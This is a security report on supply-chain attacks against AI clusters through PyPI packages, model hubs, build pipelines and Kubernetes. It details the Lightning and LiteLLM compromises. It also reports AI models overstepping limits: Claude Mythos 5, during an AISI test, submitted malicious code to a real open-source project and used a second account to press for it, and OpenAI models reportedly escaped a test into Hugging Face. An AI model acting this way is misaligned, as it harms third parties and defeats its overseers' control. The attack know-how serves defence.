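# Attacks on AI Clusters Through Open-Source Frameworks and Model Hubs

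## The open-source parts of an AI cluster and who controls them

An AI cluster is a group of machines, usually fitted with graphics processors (GPUs), that an organisation manages as one system and uses to train or run AI models. Much of its software comes from outside the organisation, including Python packages, pretrained models, datasets and the programs that allocate machine time. Most of this is open source, so anyone may read, copy and change it. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software, models or data they get from others. On an AI cluster, such an attack can put an outsider's code on machines with costly processors, private training data and access to cloud accounts.

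Suppose an engineer wants to adapt a public language model to a company's documents. The engineer installs some packages, downloads a model and a dataset, puts everything in a container and submits a job that runs on GPUs. Each step runs other people's code with the permissions of whoever started it, so each is an opening for an attacker.

### Installing the packages

The packages come from a package index, a public server that anyone can download software from. Python is the main language of AI work; its index is PyPI, and its usual installer is a program called pip. The engineer may ask for a dozen packages, and pip also downloads everything those packages depend on. Each package belongs to its maintainers, who may be a large company or a single volunteer. In practice, whoever holds the maintainers' credentials controls the package. Credentials are secrets that grant access, such as passwords,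 API keys, tokens or SSH keys. PyPI's team tries to keep malware off the index, but the blog essay *Python packaging* notes that nobody can guarantee it.

Maintainers often leave publishing a new version to a build pipeline (also called CI/CD), an automated system that tests, builds and publishes software. The pipeline needs a credential to publish, and it also runs third-party tools. An attacker who corrupts one of those tools may be able to read the credential and publish under the maintainers' name.

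Engineers have few checks on the packages they install. *Secure installs*, pip's official guidance, says that pip does nothing by default to detect remote tampering and that installation involves running arbitrary code from the packages. The 2023 guide *Use "pip install" safely* explains that a source package may run a setup script while pip builds it, which a pre-built package does not do. Refusing source packages prevents such scripts from running, but the code in a pre-built package still runs once a program imports it. A package can also place small files among the installed packages, and their executable lines run whenever Python starts, even if no program uses the package they came with, according to the documentation of Python's *site* module. Reading the code first helps little if part of it is compiled, because the reader cannot confirm that the compiled part matches the published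 source.

All of this code runs as the engineer. It can open any file the engineer can open, including saved SSH keys and cloud credentials.

The engineer can reduce the risk by pinning each dependency to one exact version, ideally by its cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Once the engineer supplies a hash for one package, pip by default requires one for every package, including indirect dependencies, because a single unchecked package could introduce malicious code. The hashes must be in the engineer's own list because the hash PyPI sends with each download protects only against accidental corruption. An attacker who can replace the file at its source could replace that hash too.

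### Pulling a model and a dataset

The model and the dataset come from a model hub, a public site where people share and download both. The largest is Hugging Face. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) says the site hosts more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, and that more than 200,000 companies use it. Jensen Huang is the chief executive of NVIDIA, the GPU maker, which agreed in September 2026 to buy the hub for $12.9 billion. The sale had not closed by 4 December 2026, according to *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026). Regardless of who owns the site, the account that uploaded a repository (the folder that holds one model or dataset) controls its contents, and anyone can open an account.

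A model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that training produced. Some weight files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, which can run code when a program loads the file. Some repositories also include Python code with the weights, because a new design may need instructions that the standard libraries lack. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found such code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%), including those of prominent models such as DeepSeek-R1. Developers created a few dozen such repositories a month in late 2022 and 4,898 in April 2025. On PyTorch Hub, a much smaller collection, all 26 repositories depended on custom code.

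Transformers, the usual library for loading these models, is meant to run repository code only if the user turns on a setting called `trust_remote_code`. Some models may not load without it. A user who turns it on is trusting a stranger's account, because the code then runs with the same privileges as any other Python program the user starts.

A dataset can do damage without running anything, because the model learns from whatever it contains.

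### Building the container

The engineer's laptop and the cluster rarely have the same software installed, so the engineer packs the job into a container, a package of software that runs partly isolated from its host machine. The isolation is partial because containers on one machine normally share the core of its operating system. Most containers start from a base image that somebody else built and published, and the engineer adds the packages and perhaps the model. The job therefore also runs code from the base image's publisher.

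In a company, an automated pipeline usually builds the container images. It holds a credential for the store where the company keeps its images, and often another for the cluster. Anything added to an image during the build reaches every machine that later runs it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced the use of a public sentiment-classification model that had more than 655,000 downloads and a public warning that its pickle file could run code. They found references to the model in 449 code repositories, five of which shipped production container images that included it.

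Code inside a container often has more permissions than it needs. According to *Identity and Access Management*, a security guide from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, containers run by default as root, the Linux user with full control. The container's isolation still limits what root can do to the host, but the person who configures the job can remove part of that isolation by requesting a "privileged" container or direct use of the host's network.

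### Running the job on GPUs

The engineer now submits the job to a scheduler, the program that decides which work runs on which machine. More than half of the world's top 100 supercomputers use a scheduler called Slurm. According to NVIDIA's *Slurm* page, a central controller assigns jobs to nodes (individual machines) and partitions (groups of nodes) based on policy and free capacity. The job then runs under the account of the user who submitted it. NVIDIA bought SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, in December 2025. It has promised to keep Slurm open source and vendor-neutral, and has made similar promises about Hugging Face. If its purchase of Hugging Face closes, NVIDIA will own the largest model hub and the developer of the leading supercomputer scheduler, while also making most of the GPUs that AI clusters use.

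Many other clusters use Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs containers across a group of machines. Companies and volunteers develop it under a foundation, while each cluster's administrators configure it. Kubernetes runs work in pods, each made up of one or more containers on the same machine, so the engineer's training job becomes one or more pods. Ray, a framework that spreads Python work over many machines, often runs on top of Kubernetes.

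Programs in a pod sometimes need to give the cluster instructions, for example to start more pods or read a stored password. They do so through a service account, an identity for software rather than a person. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, every pod gets one, and by default the system places the account's token inside the pod. Any code in the pod that can read the token can use it, including code from a PyPI package. The potential harm depends on the account's rights. The default account can do almost nothing except find out which functions the cluster offers. Administrators give wider rights to accounts that need them, and sometimes to accounts that don't. Kubernetes' *Securing a Cluster* warns that many add-on security tools request access to every secret on the cluster, which in effect gives them administrator rights.

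Tokens inside pods now expire, after an hour by default in the versions AWS describes. A build pipeline that logs in from outside the cluster may hold a token that never expires, which can make the pipeline a more valuable target for an intruder than a job running in a pod.

On rented machines, programs can also get credentials from the cloud provider's metadata service, a local address on each machine where they can look up facts about it. These temporary credentials carry the permissions of the machine's role, the list of things its owner allows it to do, such as reading from a storage bucket. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* explains that the provider renews the credentials before they expire, and that a caller can also use them from outside the machine. The service spares engineers from leaving permanent keys in files, but a malicious package on the machine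 can get the same credentials as the training script.

Pods can reach this service by default, and Kubernetes warns that the credentials there can give access to the rest of the cluster or to other services in the same cloud account. This is a common route for lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from the first machine entered to others. AWS gives the example of its own managed version of Kubernetes, where the component that assigns network addresses uses the machine's role, so every pod on the machine can in effect detach network interfaces and pull container images from the account's store.

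AWS's *EKS Auto Mode data plane* describes a more tightly managed option with a different default, under which most pods cannot reach the metadata service. Whether a bad package stays inside one training job or gets into the company's cloud account can therefore depend on a setting that the engineer who installed the package has never seen.

### Why attackers want these machines

GPU time is expensive, and a thief can use it or sell it. Training jobs also tend to have broad cloud permissions, because they read large stores of data, write results back and call outside services. The data and the finished weights may be worth more than the GPU time or the permissions. InternetUA's *Три атаки на платформи ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report that relays TechCrunch, covers several recent cases. Fireworks, a company that runs and trains open models for other developers, disclosed on 9 November 2026 that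 intruders had reached some customers' weights, datasets and billing data. In October, an attack on OpenCode targeted users' API keys for other services, and victims lost money. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI models escaped an internal test in July and broke into Hugging Face. Their target seems to have been evaluation data.

These cases are good evidence of what intruders want from AI companies but weaker evidence about supply chains. TechCrunch cautioned that the Fireworks break-in may have had nothing to do with open source.

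### Three kinds of compromise

Reports often use "supply-chain attack" for three different events.

In one kind of attack, the attacker hijacks a package or model that the victims already use and have good reason to trust. The attacker steals a maintainer's credential or corrupts the build pipeline, then publishes a bad version under the real name. The 2026 breach of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to many AI models, was an attack of this kind. Siddiq and colleagues point out that a model's reputation and download count then help the attacker, since users enable `trust_remote_code` more readily for a name they know. They also describe a variant in which the attacker alters a copy in a mirror or local cache while the original stays clean.

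Attackers without access to a trusted account can upload a malicious item under a new name. They usually copy a harmless model, add malicious code to it and present the result as an improved or compatible version. Their main task is to persuade victims to choose it.

The remaining kind is a legitimate component with an exploitable flaw. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, had such a flaw until version 0.38.0. According to the security company Rapid7, the library could run a repository's code even with `trust_remote_code` off, because its developers had put the check in the download step, and some ways of loading a model skipped that step or checked the wrong repository. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, described a related fault in Transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1, which saved a stranger's Python file to disk before asking the user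 for consent.

A flaw of this kind is a supply-chain risk only in a broad sense. The victim got it from someone else along with the software, but nobody planted it, and an attacker still has to find a way to exploit it on the victim's machine. The kinds of risk can combine. To exploit the Diffusers flaw, for example, an attacker would also need to put malicious code in a repository and get the victim's program to load it.

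The distinction matters because the remedies conflict. Installing updates promptly fixes flaws, but it is also how a hijacked release spreads. Pinning a package to a fixed version keeps out a later hijacked release but leaves old flaws in place, and it doesn't help an engineer who pinned a malicious package to begin with.

### Grades of evidence

This report also grades each case by what it proves. An attack in the wild has real victims. In a demonstration, researchers carry out an attack to show that it works. A disclosed flaw is a publicly reported weakness with no known victims, such as the faults in Diffusers and Transformers. The grade doesn't measure severity, and it can change because attackers also read disclosures and may exploit the flaws.

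Scanner counts need caution because a flag can mark a risky format as well as a planted payload. Nguyen and colleagues started from 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged, and found 3,757 of them named in public code. This shows that developers use models despite public warnings, but not that there were 3,757 attacks or malicious files. Counts of weak code can mislead even more. Siddiq and colleagues ran a tool called Bandit over the Hugging Face repositories with custom code. It reported problems in 2,824 of them, but 78% of its individual findings were assert statements, which are ordinary lines that stop a program when an assumption fails.

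## How attackers take over the releases of an AI package

Before a new version of a Python package reaches an AI cluster, a maintainer approves changes to the source code, a build pipeline turns the code into an installable package and publishes it using a credential, and the user's installer looks it up by name. An attacker who controls any of these steps can deliver malicious code under a name the user trusts. The user rarely notices because the package has the expected name and usually still works.

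### A public package that shadows a private one

An attacker can sometimes replace a package without breaking into anything, using what security researchers call dependency confusion. Many organisations keep some packages on their own index and tell pip to look there as well as on PyPI. If both indexes have a package with the same name, pip may install the public one. Anyone can register an unused name on PyPI, so an outsider who learns the name of a private package can publish their own package under that name.

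A dependency confusion attack hit PyTorch, the open-source framework that many companies and researchers use to build and train AI models, at the end of 2022. The project publishes experimental "nightly" builds on its own package index. Those builds depended on a package called torchtriton, which pip installed from the same index until an outsider uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI. adamcysec explains in *PyTorch Dependency Confusion Attack* that the installation instructions named PyTorch's index only as an extra source, so pip still checked PyPI. Sophos quotes the PyTorch team's explanation that PyPI takes precedence over an extra index. PyTorch warned that everyone who had installed the Linux nightly build through pip between 25 and 30 December had received the outsider's package, which ran a malicious program. The stable releases were unaffected.

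The program collected system information and files, then sent them out in encrypted DNS queries, according to Wiz (2022). DNS translates internet names into addresses, and many firewalls let its traffic through. The package's creator later denied any malicious intent and said the data was gone. Even if that is true, this was an attack in the wild, because the program took files from people who had not agreed to a test.

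The attacker needed no access to PyTorch's code, accounts or servers. PUPUWEB's *PyTorch-nightly Dependency Chain Compromised* (2023) reports that the PyTorch team responded by renaming the dependency to pytorch-triton and reserving a dummy package to block a repeat. This protects only PyTorch's own dependency, so every other organisation that mixes a private index with PyPI has to protect its own package names.

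### A build workflow that outsiders can influence

Most open-source AI projects keep their source code on GitHub, and many build their packages with GitHub Actions, the site's build pipeline service. A file called a workflow lists what the pipeline should do and when. Workflows often start when an outsider submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. This is useful for testing the change, but dangerous if the workflow can also reach the project's secrets. Some workflows also paste text from the pull request into a command. An outsider can hide their own command in that text and have it run on the build machine, which is called script injection.

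Ultralytics, a computer-vision library with almost 60 million downloads, had a flaw of this kind. Schneier notes in *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* that the flaw was already public when an attacker exploited it in December 2024. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) traced the malicious code to the build cache, which keeps files from one pipeline run to speed up the next. The release workflow built poisoned files from this cache into the package. The attacker did not change the library's source code, so reading it on GitHub would not have revealed the attack.

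Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that the first malicious version, 8.3.41, appeared on the evening of 4 December and stayed on PyPI for about 12 hours. It installed XMRig, a program that mines cryptocurrency on the victim's processor, and users complained about the sudden load. The maintainers then published 8.3.42 as a fix. According to Safety's *Critical Supply Chain Attack Targets Ultralytics AI Library*, the attacker still had access to the build environment, so the fix contained the same malicious code. It stayed up for an hour, and a clean version followed that day.

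Two more malicious versions appeared on 7 December. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) attributed all four versions to the hijacked workflow, but PyPI's records show that the attacker uploaded the last two directly with an API token. The maintainers had not revoked this token, and the workflow could still read it. It may have dated from before the project adopted trusted publishing, a system that gives the pipeline a short-lived credential for each release.

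Ultralytics claimed that the attack had bypassed PyPI's provenance signing, but *PyPI on Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack* (Gooding, 2024) calls this claim unfounded. Provenance is verifiable evidence of who made a file, what they made it from, and how. The provenance of the first two releases was accurate, because the project's own workflow had built them. It helped investigators rule out a stolen token and focus on the build, but it could not show whether the build was clean. The last two releases had no provenance record. A program that expected one could have rejected them, but installers did not yet check for it.

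The victims of this real-world attack were fairly lucky, because a cryptocurrency miner is easy to notice and mostly wastes electricity. With the same access, the attacker could have published a stealthy credential stealer instead.

### The project's own build machines

GitHub can run a project's workflows on temporary virtual machines, but projects that need special hardware often attach their own machines, which GitHub calls self-hosted runners. SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain* explains that these machines are not wiped between jobs by default. A program that an outsider leaves behind in one job may therefore still be running when a later job runs with the project's publishing secrets.

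John Stawinski, a researcher at the security company Praetorian, and a colleague showed in 2023 that PyTorch was vulnerable to such a takeover. This was a demonstration, and no user received a malicious release. PyTorch appeared to use GitHub's default rule, under which a maintainer must approve workflows only for first-time contributors. After PyTorch accepted their fix for a typo, the researchers counted as contributors, and workflows from their later pull requests ran on the project's machines without approval (Willison, 2024).

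The workflow files listed the secrets worth looking for. Stawinski's account, carried by PyCoder's Weekly, names keys for PyTorch's AWS storage and access tokens for its bot accounts. DevClass' *Spotlight on GitHub self-hosted runners again as researcher demonstrates attack on PyTorch* reports that the stolen secrets made it possible to upload malicious PyTorch releases to GitHub and AWS. Praetorian says the researchers could also have added code directly to PyTorch's main branch, the primary version of its source code.

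The researchers reported all this to Meta, the company that started PyTorch, and received $5,000. They also found thousands of other repositories with the same weakness, according to OODA Loop. They mainly recommended requiring approval for every outside collaborator, because the default rule let people run code without approval once they had corrected a typo.

### When the malicious code runs

Whether malicious code starts at installation, at import or at every Python start decides which machine the attacker reaches and which credentials are there.

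Code that runs at installation often runs on a build server. A careful team can install packages in a sandbox (a closed-off environment) with no secrets and little network access. SafeDep's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised* points out that this gives no protection against code that runs only when the package is imported. That code runs inside the user's own program and can read any secret the program has loaded. On an AI cluster, that program may be a training job on a GPU machine with access to the company's storage.

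The startup files that a package can leave behind reach further still, because any Python script in the same environment sets them off.

A victim need not have chosen the malicious package, because pip also installs indirect dependencies. The victims of the torchtriton attack, for example, got torchtriton by installing PyTorch. If the malicious code runs on import, some program must import the package, but libraries normally import their own dependencies, so one line in a training script can trigger dozens of imports. Many libraries also accept any recent version of a dependency, so an automated container build with no pinned versions may install a malicious release minutes after an attacker publishes it.

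### The Lightning compromise

PyTorch Lightning is an open-source framework that handles the repetitive parts of training a model with PyTorch. Its main package, `lightning`, has about 7.9 million downloads a month, according to Snyk's *lightning PyPI Compromise* (2026). In a real-world attack on 30 April 2026, the attacker published two malicious versions of the package, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3.

Machine Herald (2026) reports that the two versions were online for 42 minutes. Its article carries an AI model's byline and credits The Hacker News for the figure. Other accounts are vaguer about the removal, though Snyk says automated scanning detected the releases about 18 minutes after publication. People and automated systems usually download the package about 9,000 times in 42 minutes. Many of those downloads would have been of older, pinned versions, so the figure is not an estimate of victims, but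 it shows that a short window can still matter.

#### What the code did

The attacker added 19 lines near the top of the file that Python runs when a program imports `lightning`. These lines launched a hidden background process before the rest of the library loaded, and the library then worked as usual. The technical descriptions, including the one in Semgrep's *Shai-Hulud Themed Malware Found in the PyTorch Lightning AI Training Library* (2026), agree that the import triggered the malware, although Semgrep's report says at one point that installing the package was enough.

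The background process downloaded Bun, a legitimate program for running JavaScript, and used it to run a heavily disguised script of about 11 megabytes. SafeDep found that the script was byte-for-byte identical to one that attackers had put in several of the software company SAP's packages on npm, the JavaScript package index, a day earlier. The attack on Python users ran JavaScript because the attacker had reused this script, adding only a little Python to launch it. The script exited at once if it found Russian language settings.

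Version 2.6.2 of Lightning printed messages about its progress, which might have alerted a user. Version 2.6.3 followed within about an hour and printed nothing. In *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, written for the security company Safety, Costa takes this as a sign that a person was running the attack live and correcting mistakes.

#### What it looked for

The script searched more than 80 file locations for GitHub and npm tokens and copied every environment variable, since these often hold passwords and API keys. On GitHub's build machines, it also read the memory of the process that runs the jobs, which holds the workflow's secrets. It looked for AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud credentials, and on AWS it could get them from the metadata service. Semgrep found that the script then used the credentials it had collected to read the passwords and keys in the accounts' secret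 stores.

Makari's *Popular PyTorch Lightning Package Compromised by Mini Shai-Hulud* gives a longer list of targets, including SSH keys, Kubernetes and Docker configuration files, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. Costa could confirm from the script's readable text that it searches for GitHub, npm and cloud credentials, but not that it searches for wallets and command histories. Other researchers reported those searches after running the malware in test environments. The cloud and Kubernetes credentials are the most worrying targets for a cluster's owner, because an intruder can use them to get from one training job to the rest of the company's systems.

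The malware had several ways to send out the data it stole, in case a firewall blocked one. It could send the data to the attacker's server, upload it to a new public GitHub repository, or add it to a repository the victim already had. Makari says the malware encrypted the data before it reached the public repositories, but Semgrep describes only an encoding that anyone can reverse. If Semgrep is right, anyone who found the repositories could read some victims' credentials.

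#### How it tried to spread

With a stolen GitHub token, the malware could add files to up to 50 branches of every repository the token could change. It labelled these changes as the work of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which many developers are used to seeing in their project histories. The files made Claude Code and the VS Code editor run the malware whenever someone opened the project, so a shared repository could infect a colleague who had never installed `lightning`. Where it could, the malware also added a workflow with the harmless-sounding name "Formatter", which collected the repository's secrets each time someone pushed a change.

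With an npm token, the malware could also infect JavaScript packages. According to Semgrep, it added itself to every package the token could publish, raised the version number and published the new version, so the next developer to install it would run the malware too. The Hacker News describes a slower method, in which the malware altered packages on the developer's disk and the developer unknowingly published them. Snyk found code that could publish the packages itself. In either case, the infection entered through PyPI and spread through npm, so a team that checked only its Python packages could miss the infected JavaScript ones.

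#### How the attacker got in

Lightning AI, the company behind the framework, has not explained how the attacker obtained the right to publish. Its advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), still listed the cause as under investigation on 12 May. By then the company had revoked and replaced all the credentials in its release process. (OSV, a public database of software flaws, files the case under `pytorch-lightning`, an older package that Snyk found to be clean. A user who checks only the database could look for the wrong one.)

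The evidence suggests that the attacker skipped Lightning's release pipeline and uploaded the malicious files directly, using valid credentials. The pipeline normally publishes three related packages within seconds of each other, but on 30 April only `lightning` changed. Costa also found that the malicious files were built with different versions of Python and its packaging tools from those used for the last legitimate release. Neither malicious version had a matching release on GitHub.

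Snyk thinks the attacker probably used a long-lived PyPI token that the project kept among its GitHub secrets. Costa is more cautious and doesn't rule out a hijacked maintainer account or an infected workstation. They also disagree about version 2.6.2. Costa found no trace of it on GitHub, but Snyk reports that a maintainer marked a 2.6.2 release there on 19 March, that publishing failed, and that a user complained in April about the missing version. If Snyk is right, some users were already waiting for the version number the attacker used.

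The attacker also seems to have controlled pl-ghost, a GitHub account that normally performs automated chores for Lightning AI. Four warnings about the malicious releases appeared on the project's GitHub pages in under an hour, three of them from an engineer at the security company Socket. The pl-ghost account closed the first two after about 13 and 15 minutes and the other two after about 80 seconds each. It answered one with a picture captioned "SILENCE DEVELOPER". That day it also created and deleted oddly named branches in Lightning AI's other repositories, as earlier versions of the worm had done to test what a stolen token could change.

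Snyk suspects that one theft gave the attacker both the GitHub account and the PyPI token. The release workflow used a token for each, so anyone who could read its secrets would have had both. That would fit the facts, but nobody has shown that it happened. The project's own page was an unreliable place for users to learn about the attack while it was going on.

#### The wider campaign

This attack belongs to a series that security companies call Mini Shai-Hulud, after the Shai-Hulud worm that spread through npm in September 2025. Costa's timeline begins with the attack on the security scanner Trivy on 19 March 2026 and includes those on LiteLLM on 24 March, the command-line version of the password manager Bitwarden on 22 April and the SAP packages on 29 April. The Hacker News adds `intercom-client`, an npm package that attackers compromised soon after Lightning.

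In each case on Costa's list, the attackers used the maintainers' credentials and left the project's main source code untouched. The use of credentials helps explain the pace of the attacks, because malware that steals developers' publishing tokens can supply the access for the next attack, and some of those developers maintain popular packages.

Doolpa (2026) cites a SecurityWeek headline that reports 1,800 victims across SAP, Lightning and Intercom combined. This total does not show how many Lightning users lost credentials.

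It is also unclear who was responsible. A group called TeamPCP claimed the attack, and SafeDep and The Hacker News accept that claim. Snyk reports that specialists disagree. Wiz, a cloud security company, was highly confident that a single operator ran the campaign because the malware used the same encryption key each time. Socket thought Lightning's attacker was a different group with similar methods. A week earlier, TeamPCP had denied attacking another AI package, Xinference, and blamed a copycat.

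### Persuading the maintainer

An attacker can also ask a maintainer to accept the malicious code, and in July 2026 an AI model tried this on a real project. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had told Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated company network. AISI had left internet access on and switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project*, describes the most serious one. The model found that a server in the simulated network sometimes downloaded from a public GitHub project, so it submitted malicious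 code to that project for the server to fetch. When the maintainer refused, it sent a rewritten version and used a second account to argue for it. The maintainer still refused, and AISI (2026) confirmed in October that the incident caused no real-world harm. But AISI's August *Incident Report* called the margin narrow in several of the model's attempts, because only human vigilance had stopped them, with no technical barrier as a backup.

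## The LiteLLM compromises of 2026

Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM twice in 2026. In March they used a publishing token stolen through a security scanner. The developers then rebuilt their build pipeline, but in October an intruder made the new pipeline build, sign and publish malware.

### Why a gateway holds so many keys

Companies that sell access to AI models each have their own request format and API keys. LiteLLM translates between the formats, so a program can call more than 100 models using OpenAI's format. A developer can use it as a library inside a single program. A company can also run it as a gateway, a server that logs requests from all its teams, passes them to the model providers and enforces budgets.

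The LiteLLM gateway needs a company's key for every provider the company uses. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, explains that the gateway stores these keys together in a database, so an intruder on that one server can get into the company's accounts with all those providers. Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, found that nearly one in ten of about 3,000 internet-facing LiteLLM servers accepted a default key or required no key.

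LiteLLM is also often installed indirectly, as a dependency of other packages such as CrewAI and OpenHands, two frameworks for building AI agents, or MLflow, which tracks machine-learning experiments. The threat intelligence company SOCRadar puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 3.4 million a day in *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

### From a security scanner to PyPI

The March attack began with Trivy, an open-source program from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. Many build pipelines run it automatically, often in the same environment as the credentials they use to publish releases.

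According to SOCRadar, an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw broke into Trivy's GitHub project in late February. It exploited a workflow that gave outsiders' pull requests access to the project's secrets, and took a token with broad rights. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, and later acknowledged that the intruder may have seen the new ones. About three weeks later, TeamPCP, the criminal group that later claimed the Lightning attack, used access that had survived the replacement.

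At 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the group altered 76 of the 77 version tags of the GitHub Action that runs Trivy, and all seven tags of a companion tool. A tag is a label that points to one version of the code, but anyone with enough access can point it to another. Pipelines set to use an old version therefore ran the attackers' code. Four minutes later the group published a malicious version of Trivy itself, 0.69.4. The stolen token stopped working at 22:42 that evening, but two more malicious versions were on Docker Hub, a public store of container images, from 22 March until early the next day. Akamai, a cloud and security company, thinks the attack gave TeamPCP the secrets of every organisation whose pipeline ran Trivy during the exposure.

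LiteLLM's pipeline ran the malicious version of Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, give three reasons why this was enough to lose control of the package. The pipeline did not pin Trivy to a fixed version, so it accepted the malicious one. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, so the scanner, which only had to read the code, could also see secrets meant for other steps. Those secrets included permanent credentials for publishing to PyPI and to the project's container stores.

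Accounts differ on which part of Trivy led to the LiteLLM compromise. Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* attributes the compromise to the GitHub Action. But LiteLLM ran its pipeline on CircleCI, a different build service, and SOCRadar reports that LiteLLM installed Trivy through the operating system's package manager. If so, the compromise came through the malicious Trivy release rather than the GitHub Action's altered tags.

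The first-hand accounts suggest that the attacker stole an API token and then uploaded the malicious packages. PyPI's incident report describes a token exposed through Trivy, followed by malicious releases, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attacker bypassed the official pipeline and uploaded directly to PyPI. The source code on GitHub stayed clean. At one point, SOCRadar instead writes that the poisoned build itself published the packages.

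Version 1.82.7 appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that the malicious code in this version was in the gateway part of the package and ran only when a program imported that part. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later with an extra startup file that ran the malware whenever any Python program started on the machine, which exposed even developers who had installed LiteLLM but never used it.

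The startup file also led to the attack's discovery. It launched a new Python process to do its work, but that process read the same startup file and launched another, and so on until the machine ran out of memory. Programmers call this a fork bomb. According to Integrity360, a security company, researchers at FutureSearch found the malware at 11:48 UTC after it crashed their system. Willison (2026) links to a minute-by-minute record by Callum McMahon, who reported the malware to PyPI. McMahon used Anthropic's Claude to examine a fresh copy of the package in an isolated container, and the model suggested whom to contact at PyPI.

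At 12:44 the attackers tried to slow the response by flooding the public GitHub discussion of the malware with spam from a network of automated accounts. They also used hijacked maintainer accounts to close the discussion as "not planned".

### What the malware did

The malware first collected whatever secrets the infected process could reach, including SSH keys, database passwords, cloud credentials from files and from the metadata service, and API keys for OpenAI and Anthropic. On build machines, it also searched the memory of running processes for secrets that GitHub hides in its logs. It then encrypted the stolen data and sent it to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own, disguising the traffic as routine monitoring data. If the transfer failed, it created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and put the data there.

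In the second stage, the malware tried to move laterally through Kubernetes. If it found a service account token, it tried to read the secrets in every namespace (the divisions that separate teams or projects on a cluster) and to start a privileged pod on every machine, each with access to the host's files. If the service account had the rights to do this, an infection in a single container could reach everything else running on the cluster. An account that a pipeline uses to deploy software across the cluster could have had most of those rights.

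Finally, the malware installed a backdoor that started with the user's other background services and regularly checked the attackers' server for more code. Uninstalling LiteLLM did not remove the backdoor. SOCRadar found stolen files dated as late as 20:09 UTC that day, hours after PyPI had blocked the packages, and attributes them to machines that were still infected.

### How long the packages were available

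Published figures for the exposure in March range from 40 minutes to more than five hours, partly because they measure different things. LiteLLM says the packages were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, which prevents new installations. Dholakia and Jaff say LiteLLM's team and PyPI had deleted them by 16:00 UTC. The longer figure comes from LiteLLM's precautionary advice that anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC check their systems.

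Other estimates fall in between. Daniel Hnyk's analysis, summarised by Willison (2026), uses 46 minutes. Red Sky Alliance, drawing on Snyk's tracking of the incident, puts the quarantine at about 13:38 UTC, three hours after the first upload.

The company's own 40-minute figure is hard to reconcile with the account of the discovery. It implies a quarantine at about 11:19, but Integrity360 dates the discovery to 11:48, and McMahon could still download the malicious version while investigating. If Integrity360's time is right, the packages were probably available for more than an hour. It is safest for users to treat any installation before 16:00 as suspect, since nobody claims that the packages were available later than that.

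Hnyk used PyPI's public data to count 46,996 downloads of the two versions during those 46 minutes. If the packages stayed up longer, the true number is higher. SOCRadar's estimate of "hundreds of thousands" of automated installs in 40 minutes is too high, because LiteLLM's 3.4 million downloads a day, across all versions, average about 94,000 per 40 minutes. There were also fewer victims than downloads, since one company's build system may fetch the same package hundreds of times.

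Whether users received the malware depended on whether their dependencies were pinned. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which allowed the malicious releases to be installed. Users of LiteLLM's official container image did not receive the malware because its build used pinned dependencies.

### The August figures

In August 2026, the security companies CloudSEK and Hudson Rock published analyses of data stolen in the campaign. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that the attackers compromised more than 2,500 companies and 434,000 build pipelines, and that Hudson Rock released a 153 GB archive after examining a 195 TB file.

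The number of organisations is the most reliable of these figures, although it counts possible exposure. Analysts attributed each stolen file to an organisation using clues such as build server names and developer email addresses. Of the 2,188 organisation records SOCRadar examined, 56% carried a high confidence rating, 39% medium and 6% low. SOCRadar suggests treating the total as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

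The figure of 434,000 pipelines is probably a count of files. SOCRadar gives the same number for captured pipeline files, and a single pipeline can produce a new log every time it runs. The records for the telecoms company Orange alone cover 5,642 runs. If the figure were a count of pipelines, the average organisation on the list would have lost control of more than 170.

The unit "terabytes" also looks wrong. SOCRadar puts the collection at about 153 GB compressed and 340 GB uncompressed, and a broker on the messaging service Telegram advertised more than 150 GB of compressed data from the campaign. A 195 TB file would be over 500 times the uncompressed size, so either the unit is a mistake or the file held much more than this data.

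### How much of it came from Trivy

The name "LiteLLM breach", which most reports use, appears misleading. In SOCRadar's own analysis, 2,085 of the 2,188 organisations (95%) already appeared in the stolen data before 24 March, the day the malicious LiteLLM versions came out. The first record dates from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, 18 minutes after the malicious build of Trivy.

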